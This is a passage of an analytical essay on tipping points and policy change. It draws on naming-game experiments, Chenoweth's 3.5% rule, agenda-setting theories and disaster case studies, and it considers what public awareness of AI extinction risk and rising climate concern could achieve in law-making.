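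Then the researchers' confederates, who were already in the group, all began typing a different name and never stopped. In five groups they made up less than 25% of the members, and in the other five 25% or more. Centola and colleagues found a sharp difference:

| Confederates' share of the group | What the other players did |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (the largest such minority was 21%) | On average, 6% used the new name by the final round |
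| 25% to 27% | Between 72% and 100% adopted the new name |
| 31% | All adopted the new name |

In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. This is good evidence that tipping points can exist among real people, but the experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%.

The researchers explained the results with a model in which each player chooses the name that came up most often in the rounds they remember. With a memory of 12 rounds, which fits the players' behaviour well, the critical share is about 24%. It is a little over 10% with a memory of four rounds and 40% with a memory of 100. People with a longer history of doing things one way need to see more of the alternative before they switch.

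The tipping share also depends on preferences. In the basic model, players like the two names equally and care only about matching. If they like the new name twice as much, fewer than 10% can tip the group. A committed minority can still succeed even if the others like the old name twice as much. Centola and colleagues said their results did not match the 10% prediction, but warned that they did not expect 25% to be universal.

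### 3.5% in the streets

The third figure, 3.5%, comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Chenoweth later noticed that none had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States today, that would be about 12 million people at one time.

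Some campaigns have failed despite passing 3.5% participation. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth pointed to a 1962 revolt in Brunei, in which about 4% took part, and Bahrain's uprising from 2011, in which more than 6% did. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth presented the figure as a description of past campaigns, not a prescription for future ones.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from the size of the crowds. When one person in 30 is willing to risk arrest or worse to oppose a government, many more probably oppose it without protesting, and some soldiers and officials may already be wavering. A movement that brought out 3.5% of the population without this wider support might do much worse. Unlike the other two figures, the 3.5% figure comes from real conflicts with powerful opponents.

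### What the figures count

| Figure | Who makes up the share | What changes | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Xie and colleagues) | Simulated agents who promote one opinion and never waver | The opinion of everyone else | Nobody is committed to the other side |
| 25% (Centola and colleagues) | Confederates who always type the same name | The name that a group of 20 to 30 uses | People who have an incentive to match the majority |
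| 3.5% (Chenoweth) | Active participants at a campaign's peak | Who governs a country or territory | A government, often with police and troops |
| 10% to 25% (Existential Risk Observatory) | People who name AI when asked about extinction | Not specified | Not specified |

The last row is a suggestion from the director of the Existential Risk Observatory. Commenting on a survey similar to the Observatory's own, he said it would be "amazing to know" whether awareness of the danger from AI would reach a tipping point. He wrote that the literature on other subjects led one to expect a tipping point "somewhere between 10% and 25% awareness". He did not say which studies he meant, but the ends of the range match the figures from Xie and colleagues (10%) and Centola and colleagues (25%).

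These studies are hard to apply to the Observatory's figures because they count committed people, whereas the Observatory counts anyone who names AI. Rethink Priorities noted that naming a risk does not show how likely someone thinks it is, and a person who names AI may never mention the subject again. Awareness can also fade, whereas the agents in Xie and colleagues' model were permanently committed. When the Observatory surveyed readers of its own articles, only about half of those who had newly connected AI with extinction still did so later.

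The Observatory now counts 34% of Americans as aware. For 10% of Americans to be as committed as the simulated agents, nearly three in ten of those aware would have to promote their view at every opportunity. For 25% to be that committed, nearly three in four would have to. People can only campaign about a danger they have heard of, so wide awareness makes a large committed minority possible, but it does not show that one exists.

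Awareness also does not separate supporters of regulation from opponents. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that people who are aware often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so do some who are not. A law could therefore gain majority support while awareness stayed low. If awareness then rose, many of the newly aware might already have supported the law.

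### Why a law is different from a convention

A name for a face is a convention, which *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, because anyone who abandons it alone ends up worse off. People therefore have a reason to switch once they expect enough others to. The paper contrasts consensus that emerges from many people's interactions with consensus that an authority imposes.

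A statute is mostly the second kind. It can pass without a tipping point in public opinion, because most people don't have to change their behaviour first. But it needs a formal majority and, usually, someone to enforce it. A player who keeps using an abandoned name loses 10 cents a round, whereas a company that ignores an unenforced safety rule may save money. Even if everyone agreed that a technology was dangerous, the companies building it could still gain by carrying on.

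The sharp thresholds in law-making are in the voting rules. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 opponents can stop a bill that 59 support. In the naming game, a committed minority had to change what everyone else did, which is much harder than blocking a vote. To stop a bill, a determined industry needs only a blocking minority, and it can concentrate its money and arguments on the lawmakers most likely to join one.

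Some recent work on social tipping leaves law-making out altogether. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, joined the naming-game model to a simple model of the climate. Some simulated people are committed to climate action, the rest can change their minds, and extreme weather can shift what people hear about the subject. The share of conversation that favours action, r, then sets each year's carbon dioxide emissions:

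E = r × E_best + (1 − r) × E_worst

The best and worst cases are standard scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, with 2050 emissions of about 2 and 83 billion tonnes. If half the conversation favours action, emissions that year are about 43 billion tonnes. The model calculates this directly from opinion and includes no parliaments, budgets or power companies. Wyse and colleagues found that a committed minority matters a great deal and that an earlier tipping point leads to much lower temperatures. They also called this a toy model with qualitative results, and generally chose the numbers so that opinion tipped in about half of the runs. The model illustrates how a change of opinion could affect emissions if behaviour followed immediately, but it cannot show whether behaviour or policy would follow.

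Threshold models may describe lawmakers better than they describe the public. Legislators know one another, can see who has signed a statement, and risk looking eccentric if they sign first, so each signature makes the next one safer. ControlAI's published list of supporters in the UK Parliament could work this way. If it does, the share of briefed lawmakers who sign should rise as the list grows, even if the briefings stay the same. A steady share would suggest that the briefings persuade each lawmaker independently of who else has signed. In either case, a lawmaker who signs after 50 colleagues may still want many more to join her before she votes against a large industry.

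### Testing the range from 10% to 25%

The Observatory's American readings rose from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025, so they were inside the suggested range for those 32 months. Any AI law passed in that time would seem to confirm the idea of a tipping point. The latest reading is above the range, so a defender of the idea could also attribute any later law to the tipping point and explain the lack of one as a delay. The claim is testable only if it specifies in advance what should change, by how much and by when.

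Other risks offer a rough check on the 25% threshold. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, at least 25% of respondents named each of several kinds of event, including climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). If passing 25% tipped policy, we would expect strong and lasting measures against all of them. Yet Britain keeps its nuclear weapons, and many people who name nuclear war presumably want it to, because they think the weapons prevent one. People can be aware of the same danger and want different policies. The survey covers one country at one time, so it cannot show whether policy changed as awareness passed 25%, but it makes a general rule at that level unlikely.

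The best evidence of a tipping point in public opinion would be a year in which awareness of AI risk kept rising while news coverage fell, and rose fastest among people whose friends were already aware. In every naming game group that tipped, at least 72% of the other players switched, which suggests that the rise in awareness should be large. If awareness stayed near 40% for several years, it would be hard to argue that it had passed a tipping point at 25%.

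To test for a tipping point in policy, researchers would have to compare many states or countries. If there is one, binding limits on AI should be much more common in places just above some level of public awareness than in those just below it. If the chance of a law rises steadily with awareness, public opinion matters but there is no tipping point. If places with very low awareness pass equally strict laws, awareness isn't necessary. Researchers would also need to account for each place's wealth, governing party and whether it has a large AI industry, since any of these could affect both awareness and the law.

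Current surveys are too small to test for a threshold. With 300 respondents, a reading of 24% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could not show whether American awareness was above or below 25% in December 2025. The form of the question also affects the result. The British figures were 9% without a list and 17% with one. The Observatory's director wrote in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that he did not consider the 24% "a very meaningful number" by itself and was more confident in the upward trend. That is a sensible way to read a rough survey, but testing for a threshold requires an accurate measure of the level. A researcher would need about 300 respondents per state, or about 15,000 across all 50, to reliably distinguish a state with 20% awareness from one with 30%.

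## Why does policy move in jumps, and when does a disaster cause one?

Policy can jump even if public opinion has no tipping point. A country can go for decades without a law on a danger and then pass one within months, even though the public was nearly as worried before. Political scientists have three well-known explanations, which differ on what holds policy back between jumps and therefore on what slowly rising concern can achieve.

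### Interest fades once people see the cost

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans seldom concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains unsolved. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists, but few people pay attention apart from those it harms.
2. A striking event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
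3. People realise that a real solution would be expensive and would take something away from large groups that benefit from the way things are.
4. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. The problem stays in limbo, and interest occasionally revives.

In a student guide to the theory, Simonpoli (2023) lists three features of problems that fade in this way. They hurt a minority much more than the majority, they result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold an audience. COVID-19 lacked the first feature because it disrupted almost everyone's life.

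Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort than one the public had never discovered. But he relied on his own impressions, and Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that he did not make clear whether the government acts before or after people notice the cost. The order matters because, if the government acts first, an agency with staff, a budget and clients already exists when the public loses interest, and its employees have good reason to defend it.

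Peters and Hogwood tested the theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. In five areas, activity after the peak was on average 66% higher than before it. Housing showed the opposite pattern, with about 2.3 changes a year before its peak in the 1940s and 1.5 a year after it. The lasting effect that Downs expected is therefore common but not universal. These counts measure how active the government was but not how strict its rules were, since a new agency can be weak.

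### A problem, a proposal and a willing politician

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation in 1984, building on the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a model in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. An organisation may favour a solution long before it finds a problem to apply it to.

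Kingdon applied this idea to government and distinguished three "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years before anyone else is interested. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Kingdon called the people who try to use this window policy entrepreneurs. They might be lawmakers, officials, scientists or campaigners, and they present their existing proposal as the answer to whatever problem has just become urgent.

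Most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone uses them. Attention to a problem often moves on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, warns that Kingdon's concepts are popular because they fit almost any case, and that most scholars apply them superficially. Once a law has passed, a researcher can easily find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician that preceded it. The theory is more useful before then, as a checklist for a campaigner to check whether a draft bill exists and who would vote for it.

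### Long quiet periods and sudden large changes

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called their account punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Governments deal with thousands of subjects but can concentrate on only a few, so they leave most of the rest to small groups of officials, experts and companies, which make minor adjustments. When a subject attracts wide attention, much of that attention is critical. The policy's public image worsens, outsiders such as other committees or courts get involved, and the old arrangement can collapse.

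Suppose a technology grows more dangerous, so that its rules should tighten by one point each year, but a busy legislature ignores the subject until the rules are ten points too weak. Nothing happens for almost ten years, and then the rules tighten by ten points at once. If an accident draws attention in year seven, the rules tighten three years sooner, but by only seven points. In this example the accident determines when the law passes, but the size of the change depends on how far the rules had fallen behind.

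The main evidence that policy moves in jumps comes from budgets. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to many unrelated needs, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) examined 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2009. It found far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would produce, with few in between. L-kurtosis, a statistical measure of this pattern, is 0.123 for a bell curve and was 0.571 for the US budget. One example of a huge change is a 1950 law that raised Social Security pension benefits by 77% (Jones et al., 2003).

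Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same general pattern in several countries in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), although its strength varied with their political institutions. The pattern's exact mathematical form is less certain. Some researchers believed that budget changes followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same number. Jones later urged caution about such claims in a paper with Fatke and Breunig, *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020).

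A jump in spending doesn't always mean that policy has changed. Baumgartner and Epp ranked all the spending changes from the deepest cut to the largest increase and counted the 5% at each end as jumps. Disaster relief had 26 jumps, tied for the most of any category, while Social Security had none. A bad hurricane season raises relief payments even if lawmakers have learned nothing from it, and a quiet season lowers them again. Jumps were about as common in a president's first budget year as in later years, at about 10% of changes.

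Large changes can also come gradually. Spending on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, adjusted for inflation, mostly through steady growth. But gradual change may be getting rarer in American law. *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* (2024) reports that since 1995 there have been fewer small shifts from one term of Congress to the next, and more moderate and very large ones. It attributes this mainly to growing party conflict in congressional committees.

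### What ten years of slowly rising concern would do

If the share of people worried about a danger has risen from 20% to 40% over ten years but no new law has passed, the three theories give campaigners different advice.

In Downs's account, nothing has shocked the public yet, so it has not reached the stage of alarm. When something does, campaigners will have a short time to get a law passed before people start thinking about the cost. A slow rise in concern does little by itself, but it may make more people ready to listen when the shock comes.

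Kingdon's theory suggests that the rise in concern has helped in the problem stream, and perhaps in the politics stream too if politicians noticed the change in mood. It will not produce a law without a workable proposal. The ten quiet years are useful mainly for writing one and persuading other specialists that it would work.

Punctuated equilibrium gives the most hopeful reading of rising concern that has not produced a law, because the concern may have added to a backlog that will eventually make the response larger. However, the theory does not predict when that will happen, so even after thirty years without a law, a group can still tell its donors that the backlog is growing.

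None of the three predicts that policy will tighten a little each time concern rises a little. This is compatible with the studies of responsiveness, in which each extra point of support raises the chance of adoption by a small amount. If policy on each of a hundred issues jumps at a different level of support, the average across all of them rises smoothly.

### What Birkland measured in Congress

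In all three theories, disasters can contribute to policy change, but most disasters do not lead to major laws. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some focusing events matter more than others.

Birkland set out to explain changes in the agenda. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), a set of slides summarising the work, lists the possible causes he examined: news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people and groups spoke up about it, and their attitude towards existing policy. He also recorded what witnesses talked about when they testified to Congress.

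The model explained earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses mostly talked about disaster relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but about the national programme to reduce earthquake damage when discussing earthquakes in general. For hurricanes, the main subject was relief in both cases. The earthquake hearings therefore had advocates of long-term prevention who kept working on it between disasters, while the hurricane hearings had few.

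Earthquakes have also influenced legislation more than hurricanes have. An earthquake in Long Beach, California, in 1933 led to the Field Act on safer school buildings, and one in San Fernando in 1971 led to laws on hospitals and on mapping faults. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but no equivalent for windstorms until 2004. The only hurricane Birkland knew of that had influenced state policy as much as these earthquakes was Andrew in 1992, which exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes in Florida.

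He gave several reasons for the difference. A large community of engineers and scientists wanted a national earthquake programme. Earthquakes strike without warning, which makes people dread them more, and many large ones hit the same state. Engineers can also make buildings safer in earthquakes, whereas protection from hurricanes often means unpopular limits on where people may build.

Birkland described natural disaster policy as "policy without publics", in which technical experts largely take the role that a mass movement might play elsewhere. California could get strict earthquake rules without a large, worried public organised around the issue, but it needed engineers who knew what they wanted and were still involved after the next earthquake.

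### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Pictures showed oil-covered birds and sea otters, and workers trying to clean the rocks (NOAA 2015). Birkland credits public outrage over this damage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spills. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the accident.

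For years, the main obstacle had been a dispute over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws on spills. One lawyer interviewed for *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) said that the spill "finally gave the political push" to get past it. Congress let the states keep their own rules and phased in a requirement for stronger, double-hulled tankers, with more time for smaller ships.

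The basic design for a new oil spill law already existed. Congress had copied the liability rules for oil spills into its 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, but that law did not cover oil spills (Eisner 2014). By 1989, the staff working on the new law had years of drafts and arguments to draw on.

The opposition was also unusually weak. One of Mulkern's sources, Jerry Taylor of the libertarian Cato Institute, said Bush wanted an environmental record for his re-election campaign. The oil industry supported the final act. The House passed its version by 375 votes to 5, and both chambers approved the final text unanimously. In return for this agreement, the act limited what companies would have to pay in damages to $75 million. According to Taylor, Bush had threatened to veto the bill without such a limit.

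Ten years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident received enormous attention. It came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988. Regulators demanded better operator training and emergency planning, but Congress passed no law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland concluded that the accident had "less concrete results".

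His two reasons were that the effects were intangible and that nuclear politics was already highly polarised. Most of the damage at Three Mile Island was inside the reactor building, so there was no ruined coastline to photograph. (The AI incidents of 2026 are similar, since computer intrusions leave little to film.) Opponents of nuclear power could call the accident a narrow escape, while supporters could say that the safety systems had protected the public. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, observed that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. Both sides of the nuclear debate had the organisation and arguments to do so.

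A later spill shows that dramatic harm is not enough to cause a jump in policy. BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and their Senate leader had a bill to remove the $75 million limit. Mulkern reported that Republicans, the main oil industry association and some Democrats from oil-producing states opposed it. Her sources also mentioned more polarised parties, local jobs and an approaching election. The government broke up the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Congress later sent most of the fines to the Gulf states but never removed the limit.

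### The same news in different countries

Accidents within one country are hard to compare because they differ so much. The Fukushima disaster avoids this problem because every country saw the same accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to a nuclear plant on Japan's coast, and three reactors melted down.

Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government took Germany's oldest reactors offline. It also suspended a policy it had adopted only a few months earlier, which extended the working lives of German reactors by an average of 12 years. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg's state election to lead its next government, ending almost 58 years of rule by Merkel's party. That summer, parliament voted to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

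France kept nearly all its reactors and continued to get most of its electricity from them. Britain continued to plan new ones, and American regulators approved two in Georgia less than a year after the accident. Switzerland joined Germany in moving away from nuclear power by deciding not to replace its reactors, and Italian voters rejected a return to it. These different responses show that news of a disaster does not determine policy.

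Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and a Green party with long experience in parliament. A 2002 law had already set out a detailed plan for a gradual exit. Merkel's 2010 extension had reversed much of that law despite large protests, so policy had just moved further from what many Germans wanted, in the terms of the thermostatic model. Fukushima hastened the exit by more than a decade compared with the 2010 extension, which roughly restored the schedule in the 2002 law. The accident helped an existing majority get its way and gave the government a respectable excuse for changing its mind.

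### Which conditions matter most?

Four conditions recur in these cases: visible harm, an organised group with a ready proposal, a clear culprit, and a divided or weakened opposition.

| Case | Visible harm | Group with a ready proposal | Clear culprit | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez (1989) | Oil on birds and beaches | Yes, after years of work on bills | Exxon and the ship's captain | Weak | Oil Pollution Act |
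| Three Mile Island (1979) | Very little | Active groups on both sides | Blame shared by operators, designers and regulators | Strong | Stricter safety rules, no comparable law |
| Deepwater Horizon (2010) | Deaths and a huge spill | Yes, a bill to remove the damages limit | BP | Strong | The limit stayed in the law |
| Fukushima, seen from Germany | Severe, but abroad | Yes, the 2002 exit law | Nobody in Germany | Collapsed | Exit by the end of 2022 |
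| Fukushima, seen from France | Severe, but abroad | Greens, with far less power | Nobody in France | Strong | Nearly all reactors kept |

A clear culprit helps to explain the anger at Exxon, but having one helped little against BP, and Germany changed course without one. Visible harm seems to matter more, though it can happen in another country. For example, Birkland's list of earthquake laws includes two that California passed in 1986 after an earthquake in Mexico City.

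Both successes in the table had a proposal ready, but there was also one after Deepwater Horizon, and it was not enough. The strength of the opposition matches the results best. Its influence is still a reasonable guess and not a measured effect, because there are only five cases and they were chosen for being informative.

Calling an opposition weak because it lost would also be circular. A useful prediction needs evidence from before the vote, such as an industry association saying that it could accept a bill, or a party leader dropping an earlier promise. In Germany, the government suspended its own policy months before parliament voted. In the Exxon case, the industry had reasons to accept a law that also protected smaller companies from unlimited claims. Both are better evidence of a weakened opposition than the final vote count.

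### The disasters that nobody remembers

Lists of disasters and the laws that followed them can be very misleading, because anyone who starts from famous laws and looks for the disasters behind them will miss every disaster that changed nothing. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on the law's origins, gives a typical list: toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State led to Superfund, a chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, led to an American law on emergency planning, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the Oil Pollution Act. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a reference entry on focusing events, notes that not every event works as a focusing event.

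A law can also follow a disaster by coincidence. If a legislature passes an environmental law every two years whatever happens, one will follow every environmental disaster within two years, and people will naturally connect them.

This objection is fairly weak in the case of the Exxon Valdez. Congress had failed to pass a liability law for fourteen years, so one was not simply due. Even if a law had had a 1 in 15 chance of passing each year, the chance of it passing within 17 months of the spill would have been only about 9%. People who worked on the bill also described how the spill changed the negotiations. But earlier spills had not produced that law. In December 1976, the tanker Argo Merchant broke up off Massachusetts and lost more than 7 million gallons of oil, most of which drifted out to sea. Congress passed a tanker safety law in 1978, but the dispute over liability continued for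 another twelve years.

A disaster does not necessarily make politicians more likely to support environmental bills. Between 1973 and 2002, the House of Representatives voted on 15 bills that followed Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez and that a leading environmental group considered important. On average, members were about 5 percentage points less likely to vote the way environmentalists wanted on these bills than on other environmental bills in the same year. They were also 2 points more likely to miss the vote, perhaps to avoid taking a public position.

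The most likely explanation is that disasters encouraged strong environmentalists to propose more ambitious bills. The sponsors of the disaster bills voted with environmentalists 73% of the time over their careers, compared with 57% for other sponsors. A legislature can therefore end up considering a stricter proposal after a disaster even if few members have changed their minds. However, support did rise on the bills linked to Love Canal and Bhopal. The environmental group also usually left out votes on which nearly everyone agreed, so the figures may miss some cases in which a disaster united Congress.

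A fair count would include every accident above a certain size, even those that never became famous, and compare policy in the years before and after each one. It would also include similar periods without an accident. Birkland's approach is closer to this than a list of famous laws is, because he started with types of disaster and kept the cases in which little changed, including most of the hurricanes he studied.

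## What has decades of concern about climate change produced?

Researchers have used decades of polls and laws from many countries to study why people worry more about climate change in some years than in others, and whether governments do more about it when concern rises. They cannot compare policy in the year before climate change with policy in the year after, because it did not happen on a single date.

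### What raises and lowers concern

The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Gallup figures cited in Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. The scientific case for action did not weaken after 2007, so something else must have caused the decline.

To find out what changes public concern about climate change, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning for and against action, and signals from party leaders. They measured those signals using press statements, votes and hearings in Congress. They also controlled for the state of the economy, the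 oil price and American war deaths.

Party leaders and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. An index of this concern, which roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat, stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005. It climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell back below 45 by the end of 2008. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Ohio State University, concern rose while Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate bills. It fell as Republicans voted against environmental measures more often and the financial crisis put people out of work. Concern rose briefly once more in the spring of 2009, when Democrats were promoting a climate bill in the House.

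Neither extreme weather nor new research in scientific journals had a measurable effect on public concern about climate change. Major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small effect. Media coverage had a larger one, but it mostly reflected the economy and what politicians and campaigners were saying. Jenkins concluded that people's views shift with what political leaders tell them, so people do not simply learn about the threat and then call for action. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, he and Brulle argued that education alone was unlikely to create lasting support for action, and that communication had to be part of a wider political strategy.

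These results come from only 36 quarters, which is very little data for separating so many influences, especially as several of them changed at once in 2008. Politicians also read polls, so some of the link between leaders and the public may come from the public influencing leaders. A later version of the analysis, which continued to 2013, did find that weather had an effect. Party leaders still mattered, and scientific information still had no effect.

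*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) used nearly 200 polls to track how many Americans doubted climate science between 1986 and 2014. Doubt changed along with what party leaders said in the news, and the link was strongest for statements by Democrats. Merkley and Stecula argued that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders, and an experiment with 3,000 Americans gave this explanation some support. A warning from a prominent Democrat may therefore raise average concern while making Republicans more sceptical, so a campaign could gain supporters and still fail to pass a law that needs votes from both parties.

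### Does policy follow?

The broadest test across countries comes from Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?* They studied the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010. Comparable polls did not exist for all six countries, so they read two newspapers from each and recorded claims for and against climate protection. They left out claims by members of the government. Their measure of opinion was:

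Opinion = (claims for − claims against) / all claims

This measure equals 1 if every claim favours action and 0 if the two sides are equal. Salience was a separate measure, the share of articles about climate change. It reflects the news media's attention to the issue, not the issue's weight in people's votes. The outcome was the number of new national climate policies (including taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels) each year, which ranged from 0 to 16.

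Governments adopted more policies when opinion had been favourable the year before, and also when it had just become more favourable. In the simplest model, a swing from evenly divided claims to unanimous support was associated with about 4.5 more policies a year. Real swings are smaller: if claims for action rose from 70% to 80%, with all the others against it, that would add about 0.9 of a policy a year. By comparison, cabinets made up entirely of left-wing parties adopted about four more policies a year than cabinets with no left-wing parties.

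Schaffer and colleagues then matched claims about a particular subject, such as buildings or renewable energy, with policies on the same subject. Favourable opinion again went with more policies. Coverage alone did not, but opinion had more effect when coverage was also rising. This makes sense if politicians notice an issue because of coverage and decide what to do about it based on public opinion. For example, heavy coverage of an unpopular carbon tax could easily lead them to abandon it.

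The people whose claims appear in newspapers include scientists, companies and campaigners, so governments may have been responding to organised groups as much as to the general public. Because the study counts policies, a label on refrigerators counts as much as a carbon tax. The main analysis had only 89 observations. The study is good evidence that climate policy followed the public debate, but it provides little evidence on whether that policy was strong enough to have much effect.

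Research within single countries has similar findings. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, cited by Schaffer and colleagues, found that the salience of climate change in American states affected how much climate policy those states adopted. For Canada, *Issue Responsiveness in Canadian Politics* (2023), which had not yet been peer reviewed, compares Google searches with questions in the House of Commons between 2006 and 2021. When the public searched more for climate change, parties talked about it more, though some responded more than others. Asking a question in parliament doesn't commit anyone to action, so this is the lowest level of response.

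### The wave of 2018 to 2020

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported on what it would take to keep global warming to 1.5°C. Over the following year, school strikes spread from Sweden to much of the world. Green parties gained seats in the European Parliament election of May 2019, which some newspapers called the first climate election. Britain, Germany and the European Union then tightened their climate laws.

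| Place | Before the wave | New law | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A 2008 law required emissions 80% below 1990 levels by 2050 | 2019: net zero emissions by 2050 | The target remains, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the 2008 law |
| Germany | Emissions targets, but no general climate law | 2019: a 55% cut by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector | Stricter targets in 2021, looser rules for individual sectors in 2024 |
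| European Union | A 40% cut by 2030 | 2021: a 55% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2050 | In 2025, governments agreed to delay a new carbon price on heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028 |

Public concern probably sped up these laws and made them stricter, but work on all of them had already begun. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready when the politics became favourable. The British government asked its climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, a week after the 1.5°C report and before the largest protests. Parliament then only had to change one number in an existing law, which the House of Commons approved without a formal vote. Germany's governing parties had promised a climate law in their coalition agreement of March 2018, and the European Commission proposed a climate-neutral Europe that November.

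The effect of the wave is easier to see in details such as Germany's carbon price. The German government announced its climate package on 20 September 2019, while hundreds of thousands of people were on strike for the climate. The package included a starting price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide from heating and road fuel. The Greens, who had done well in recent elections and shared power in many German states, used their position in the upper house to get the price raised to €25. Public concern worked here through votes for a party that already wanted a higher price.

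By the spring of 2020, COVID-19 had displaced climate change in the news, but the EU still completed its climate law in June 2021. Leaders had already committed themselves, and officials kept working on it. Climate laws also gave courts something to enforce. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's 2019 climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, and the government responded with stricter targets. In 2022 and again in 2024, the British High Court ruled that the government's plans for cutting emissions were inadequate. A law passed while people are paying attention can therefore keep working after they stop, if somebody has the power to enforce it.

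Americans read the same report and saw the same strikes, but Congress passed no large climate law until 2022. In Britain and Germany, the main conservative party was in government and accepted the goal of cutting emissions, while in the United States the parties disagreed about whether to have one at all. After Fukushima, too, the same news led to very different policies depending on domestic politics.

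### A majority that underestimates itself

Most people in the world say they want more climate policy. The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues organised nearly 130,000 interviews in 125 countries, which together have 92% of the world's population, according to IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, an interview with the researchers, reports that 89% wanted their government to do more.

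Our World in Data reports that 69% of people in the same survey said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. On average, they guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. People underestimated each other's willingness in every country, which is a clear case of the pluralistic ignorance described earlier.

It is less clear that correcting the mistake would change policy. People can tell an interviewer they would give 1% of their income without having to pay it, which on an income of $50,000 would be $500 a year. Some of those who guessed low may have judged realistically how many of their neighbours would actually pay. The survey also did not measure how important people consider climate change relative to other issues. If nearly nine in ten people want more action and most governments still move slowly, a lack of public agreement is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

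### What happens when people get the bill

Climate policies help nearly everyone a little, but some visibly burden a few people. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, studied how this affected a government in Ontario, Canada. In 2009 the Liberal government passed a law that encouraged companies to build wind turbines and stopped local authorities from blocking them. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but more than 50 local groups campaigned against the Liberals over it.

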